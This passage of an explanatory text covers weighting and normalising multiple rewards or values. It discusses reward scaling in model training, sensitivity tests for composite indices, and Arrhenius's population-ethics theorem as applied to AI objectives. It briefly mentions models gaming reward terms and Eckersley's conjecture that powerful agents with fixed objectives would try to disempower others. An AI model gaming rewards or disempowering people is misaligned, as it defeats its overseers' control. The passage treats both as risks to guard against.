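The simplest protection against dividing scores by a tiny deviation is to add a constant to the deviation first. Chen and colleagues do this for rewards that barely vary, such as a format reward that nearly every answer earns. The constant must be large enough, however. In the example of the unreliable grader, adding a millionth leaves the highest score at 1.22, while adding 0.05 reduces it to 0.02. A larger constant also weakens small but real differences, so the developer should choose it by measuring how much the grader's scores vary for the same answer.

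Caps stop one reward from taking nearly all the weight. APEX's formula keeps any weight from exceeding 7.4 times another. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between their weights is bounded if the update steps shrink fast enough, but the bound can be very loose. With three rewards, equal starting weights, gradients no longer than 1 and values of η/μ that add up to 1, the bound is about 400. A developer who wants to keep one reward from dominating would do better to set a much lower cap directly.

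Slow updates keep one unusual batch from changing the weights too much. APEX averages its gradient estimates over time, with the previous average making up 80% of each new one. When gradient length, one of APEX's three factors, set the weights alone, training began normally, but the model's behaviour later showed sudden, sharp changes. Removing any one of the three factors reduced the hypervolume by 10 to 15%.

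Gates have better experimental support than caps, because Liu and colleagues tested the same model with and without a gate. Gates suit goals that have value only when another goal is met, such as brevity, which is useful only if the answer is correct. Before training, Rangapur and colleagues also guard against gaming by testing every reward term on transcriptions known to be correct.

Fixed reference data can keep the meaning of a score constant. Chen and colleagues reward their model for describing an image in a short list of facts, and they compare each list's length with the average in an earlier set of training data. That average stays the same throughout training, although the penalty for length starts at zero and grows during the early steps. Developers could likewise measure each reward's standard deviation once, on a stored set of answers, and use that figure from then on. This would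 prevent the sixteenfold rise in the penalty for a formatting slip. It would also keep the exchange rates between rewards fixed, as an analyst does by keeping a fixed list of plans. The stored set should include many failures, since answers from a model that almost always succeeds would give a standard deviation close to zero.

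## Testing the finished function, and when to refuse one

An analyst can score, scale and weight the values carefully and still produce a ranking that nobody would defend. The analyst can find many of the faults by changing one part of the function at a time and checking which decisions change.

### Removing one value at a time

A simple check is to remove a value, rank the options again and count the pairs that swap places. In the epidemic example, the plan that is better for freedom of movement is worse for lives saved in seven of the 15 pairs of plans. The table shows how many of those seven pairs reverse at each of three exchange rates when the analyst removes each value in turn.

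| Free movement counts as | Pairs reversed without freedom | Pairs reversed without lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 0 | 7 |
| 65 lives | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 lives | 7 | 0 |

At 65 lives, each value decides some of the disputed pairs. If a value decided none, that would be a bad result, because it would never override the other value. In a function with many values, a value may also decide none because it happens to agree with the rest on the present list, so the analyst should try another list before concluding that the weight is wrong.

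*Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026) applies this test to a ranking of 24 countries. The index has 12 variables in three groups, which cover animal use, the quality of government and the direction of agricultural research. Removing any single variable left a rank correlation of at least 0.865 with the original ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical, but removing the whole government group lowered it to 0.681. The analyst should also remove related values together, because when only one is removed, the others can keep the ranking much the same. Individual positions can change a lot even when the correlation is fairly high. The United States moved ten places in the ranking with a correlation of 0.865.

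### The weight at which a choice flips

The next check is to find how far a weight must move before two options swap places. Suppose that x leads y overall and scores higher on value i. The two options tie when the weight on i falls by

δ = [U(x) − U(y)] / [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

where the scores are the normalised ones. If δ is larger than the weight itself, no cut can reverse the ranking. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to find the most critical criteria for placing fusion plants on retired coal sites.

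Under range normalisation with weights of 0.5 each, plan A totals 0.65 and plan D totals 0.50. A's freedom score is higher by 1, so lowering freedom's weight by 0.15, to 0.35, makes the plans tie if the other weight is unchanged. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 turns 0.35 into 0.41. A therefore beats D when freedom's weight exceeds 0.41, which means valuing free movement above 70 lives.

Few people could say whether a weight of 0.41 is too high, but an official can think about a rate of 70 lives. If she accepts any rate from 40 to 90 lives, she accepts weights from 0.29 to 0.47, a range that includes the flip point, so her judgments don't support the function's winner. If she accepts only rates from 40 to 60 lives, D wins throughout and she doesn't need to be more precise.

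### Varying all the weights together

Several small errors can together reverse a choice that none of them would reverse alone. The Government Analysis Function therefore advises analysts to change inputs one at a time and then in combination. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes a standard method for doing this with weights. A program draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and records how often each option takes each place. It also averages the weights under which each option ranks first, which shows what priorities would lead someone to choose that option.

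If freedom's weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, A comes first in 59% of draws and D in 41%. Freedom's weight averages 0.71 in the draws where A comes first, which makes free movement worth 240 lives, and 0.21 in the draws where D does, which makes it worth 26. These percentages depend heavily on how the program draws the weights.

| What the program draws | How often A comes first |
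|---|---|
| A weight on freedom from 0 to 1 | 59% |
| The same, after plan G (confinement and 200 extra deaths) joins the list | 81% |
| An exchange rate from 40 to 90 lives | 40% |

The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a plan is right. The analyst should draw weights from the range of trade-offs that people accept, and should worry if the top-ranked plan changes with the sampling method or comes first only under weights that nobody holds.

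An analyst can also vary the formula. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on ten invented countries. One method was a plain average, and 13 of the other 16 agreed closely with it, with rank correlations of 0.88 or more. But a country with the worst environmental scores and good social ones came first under one method and last under others. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a few countries, mostly in the middle ranks, were sensitive to the choice of weights and formula. Reporting each option's best and worst rank is an easy way to show which positions are secure.

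### One value under two names

ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns that overlapping criteria can make an analyst count the same thing twice. With only freedom and lives, equally weighted, A beats D by 0.65 to 0.50. Suppose the authority adds "hospital admissions avoided" to its values, and every plan avoids ten admissions for each life it saves. With three equal weights, D beats A by 0.67 to 0.53, because the disease's effects now have two-thirds of the weight instead of half, although nobody decided to care more about them.

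The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises analysts to study how indicators vary together before combining them. A high correlation warns that two indicators may measure the same value, but does not prove it. In the animal welfare index, the scores for the rule of law and civil liberties correlate at 0.94, and together they make up two-fifths of the government group. The index keeps both because they are different ideas and no correlation exceeds 0.95. But a cut-off cannot show whether two values are the same, because separate values may rise and fall together on one list of options and diverge on another.

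It is more useful to ask the official to compare two plans that save the same number of lives, the second of which avoids more hospital admissions. If she has no reason to prefer the second plan, counting admissions duplicates the value of lives saved. If she prefers it because she wants to spare people the illness or keep beds free for others, she should set the weights for lives and admissions together, allowing for their overlap. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) offers a related check, which compares each variable's stated weight with its measured influence on the total.

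### Options far outside the usual range

People set weights and curves with ordinary options in mind, so the analyst should also test the function on some extraordinary ones. Suppose a plan confines everyone for ten years and saves 101 lives. Because freedom has only two levels, this plan scores 0 on freedom, the same as D, which saves 100 lives with three weeks of confinement. With free movement worth 65 lives, the ten-year plan comes first overall. Changing the weights cannot put D above it, because the freedom score treats ten years of confinement the same as three weeks.

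The function fails this test when it ranks first an option that everyone involved would immediately reject. The analyst may be able to repair it with a finer score or a limit on the length of confinement. If each repair puts another absurd option first, the authority should use the function only within the range where people have checked its results.

Someone also has to decide how to score options that fall outside the scale's range. The Government Analysis Function lets analysts extend the scale to cover these options or exclude them from the start. If the scale were capped instead, a plan that saves 5,000 people would get the same score for lives saved as plan D.

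These cases matter most when someone is searching for high totals. A committee with six plans may never see an absurd one, but a program that generates millions is likely to find one. A milder version of the problem affects public indices. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, once an average becomes a target, people can raise it by improving whatever is easiest, even if something else gets worse.

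### An eleven-part welfare function

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) presents and criticises a simulation that compares a central economic planner with two kinds of market. The simulation measures welfare loss in eleven parts, including unmet need for essential goods, inequality, rights violations and administrative cost, and combines them using 25 sets of random weights. The planner had a lower loss than the markets under every set of weights in all 15 simulated economies, and again in 100 further economies with 100 sets of weights.

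The random weights did not correct for the different ranges of the eleven parts. In a simulated fuel shortage, unmet essential need was 0.08 under the planner and 0.78 under the ordinary market. With a weight of 0.12, this part would account for 0.08 of the total gap of 0.20 between them. A part that differed by only 0.02 would need a weight 35 times as large to contribute as much, which is impossible because the weights add up to 1.

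The program was also meant to guarantee weights of at least 0.12 for essential need and for rights. It raised both weights to that level and then rescaled all eleven to add up to 1. If the two weights start at 0.02 and 0.03, raising them brings the sum to 1.19, and rescaling then cuts each to about 0.10, which is below the minimum. Setting aside 0.12 for each and dividing the remaining 0.76 at random would have kept both weights at or above the minimum.

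Other faults were in the scores, so testing the weights could not find them. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no weight on rights could count against the planner. In a typical economy, the market simulation had no firm to supply 61 of the 150 industries, while the planner set a supply target for every industry. Running more economies only repeated these errors, much as the lung committee's simulations repeated the mistake about blood type.

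For a weighted sum, Fernández Salguero recommends working out exactly which weights make each option win. The boundary between two options is flat, because the difference between their totals is a weighted sum of the differences in their scores. With two values, the boundary is a single weight, such as 0.41, at which the winning option changes. An option can match or beat another under every possible set of weights only if it is at least as good on every value. Eleven comparisons, one per value, would therefore settle whether it does, which 25 random draws of weights cannot do.

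### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Passing these tests shows only that a function works on the cases the analyst tried. Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function at all. His evidence is a set of theorems in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them uses four conditions:

- **Quality.** There is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
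- **Inequality aversion.** For any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare, there is some larger number of people at the lowest level for which the following holds. Giving everyone the middle level is at least as good as combining the well-off group with those people.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
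- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

Suppose that P below is a population of the kind the quality condition describes, and that a million extra people are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Population | Total welfare | Average | Best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
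| Q: the same 1,000 at 101, plus 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | 101 |
| R: 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | 2 |
| S: 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | 3 |

1. Q is at least as good as P, by dominance addition.
2. R is at least as good as Q, by inequality aversion.
3. S is better than R, by egalitarian dominance.
4. P is at least as good as S, by quality.

A utility function would need u(P) ≥ u(S) > u(R) ≥ u(Q) ≥ u(P), which would make u(P) greater than itself. Learning the function from people's choices does not help, since a learned function also ranks every pair.

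### Which condition could go?

The table's last three columns show the effect of giving up each of three conditions. Total welfare puts S above P, so it breaks the quality condition and leads to the repugnant conclusion, which some philosophers accept. Average welfare breaks dominance addition because it puts P far above Q, although in Q the original people are better off and everyone added has a life worth living. Ranking populations by their best-off person breaks inequality aversion, since it puts Q above R to benefit a thousand people. Egalitarian dominance is the hardest to deny, because R has no advantage over S.

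Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these choices into a powerful system while people are so uncertain and divided about them. That is a good reason for caution in decisions that affect how many people will exist. It is a much weaker reason for the epidemic authority if its plans all affect the same people. The cycle cannot arise then, because quality and dominance addition both compare populations of different sizes.

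He suspects that similar theorems hold for conflicts among freedom, knowledge and fairness. But conflict alone is not enough to produce a theorem, since a weighted sum of freedom and lives satisfies the Pareto condition and never ranks the six plans in a cycle. To extend the argument, someone would have to find conditions on those values that are as compelling as Arrhenius's and contradict each other.

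### Does uncertainty escape the theorem?

Eckersley proposes objectives that leave some comparisons open, such as a set of utility functions. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open, such as P with S and P with Q. If only the comparison between P and S were open, the other three conditions would still put S above R, R at least level with Q, and Q at least level with P, so S would rank above P.

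The system then never ranks S above P or P above Q, which is a gain. But leaving P and S unranked does not meet the quality condition, which requires P to be at least as good as S. No partial ranking can satisfy all four conditions, because the same cycle would appear. A partial ranking can satisfy a weaker version, with "not worse than" in place of "at least as good as".

His other proposal assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. This can spread the violations among the four conditions but not remove them, because each ranking breaks at least one. The chances of breaking each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has a 1/4 or greater chance of being broken. With n conditions in a cycle, that minimum is 1/n.

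Suppose four rankings are equally likely, and each breaks a different condition. The system is then 75% confident that Q is at least as good as P, and equally confident of the steps from Q to R, from R to S and from S back to P. If it compares two populations at a time and always picks the likelier winner, its choices form a cycle. If it compares all four together, each has a 25% chance of being best. Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the system would then ask for supervision, because no population leads by a set margin. Averaging several utility functions to break the tie would produce another utility function, and the theorem would apply again.

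A system with an uncertain ranking must still decide what to do. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also affects who will exist. Uncertainty is still useful if it makes a system stop and ask before it acts on a large scale. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. If true, this would be a stronger reason for uncertain objectives than the theorem, but he does not prove it.

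### Limits, separate budgets and shortlists

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues suggest that the simplest transparent formula is adequate when rankings are stable, and that the formula's developers should ask whether a single number is justified when they are not. An authority that refuses to use a single function still has to choose somehow, and each alternative gives up some consistency to protect something else.

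Hard limits protect claims that should not be traded for gains elsewhere. Fernández Salguero points out that in a weighted sum, enough extra output can make up for a rights violation, and recommends discarding outcomes that violate rights before scoring the rest. The drawback, as with any threshold, is a sudden jump at the limit. The authority should also set its limits openly, because the choice of formula can create one by accident. In the example with ten invented countries, multiplying the scores gave zero both to a country with the worst environmental scores and to one with the worst social scores, which hid the difference between them. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues would give a country that fails a limit the lowest score rather than exclude it from the ranking, since exclusion could reward failing on purpose.

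Giving each value or worldview a separate budget protects its funding, however large the stakes become for another, and requires no common scale. But separate budgets can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose a lives fund and a freedom fund can each afford one project.

| Fund | Project | Lives saved | People released early from quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Lives | 2 | 9 | 5,000 |
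| Freedom | 3 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Freedom | 4 | 5 | 5,500 |

Each fund considers only its own value, so the funds choose projects 1 and 3, which save 10 lives and release 6,000 people. Projects 2 and 4 would save 14 lives and release 10,500 people. If the funds could bargain, as delegates do in a moral parliament, they could agree on projects 2 and 4. Even then, whoever divides the money between the funds is in effect weighting their values.

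Using weighted scores only to draw up a shortlist leaves the final trade-off to people. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes a British procedure in which analysts first discard options that fail set standards. If none of the remaining options clearly leads, they rank them by weighted scores and draw up a shortlist for detailed cost-benefit analysis. For public spending, government policy allows weighted scoring only at the long-list stage.

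The analyst should shortlist every plan that no other plan matches or beats on all values. This is safer than shortlisting only the plans that win at some exchange rate, which would exclude reasonable compromises such as the partial lockdown.

Shortlists can make decisions less consistent, because two committees, or the same committee a year later, may choose differently from the same list. Written reasons and a record of rejected plans reduce this problem. Choosing from a shortlist also takes too long for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour. And people may just pick the option with the highest total, since, as Eckersley notes, they tend to question decision aids too little.

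Showing the committee each option's separate scores makes that less likely. In 2026 the United Nations' expert group on alternatives to GDP presented a dashboard of indicators and proposed no composite index. A total can hide large differences between its parts. In the animal welfare index, Sweden and Kenya have the two lowest risk scores, 0.32 and 0.34, but Sweden has strong government and high animal use, while Kenya has weaker government and the lowest animal use of the 24 countries.
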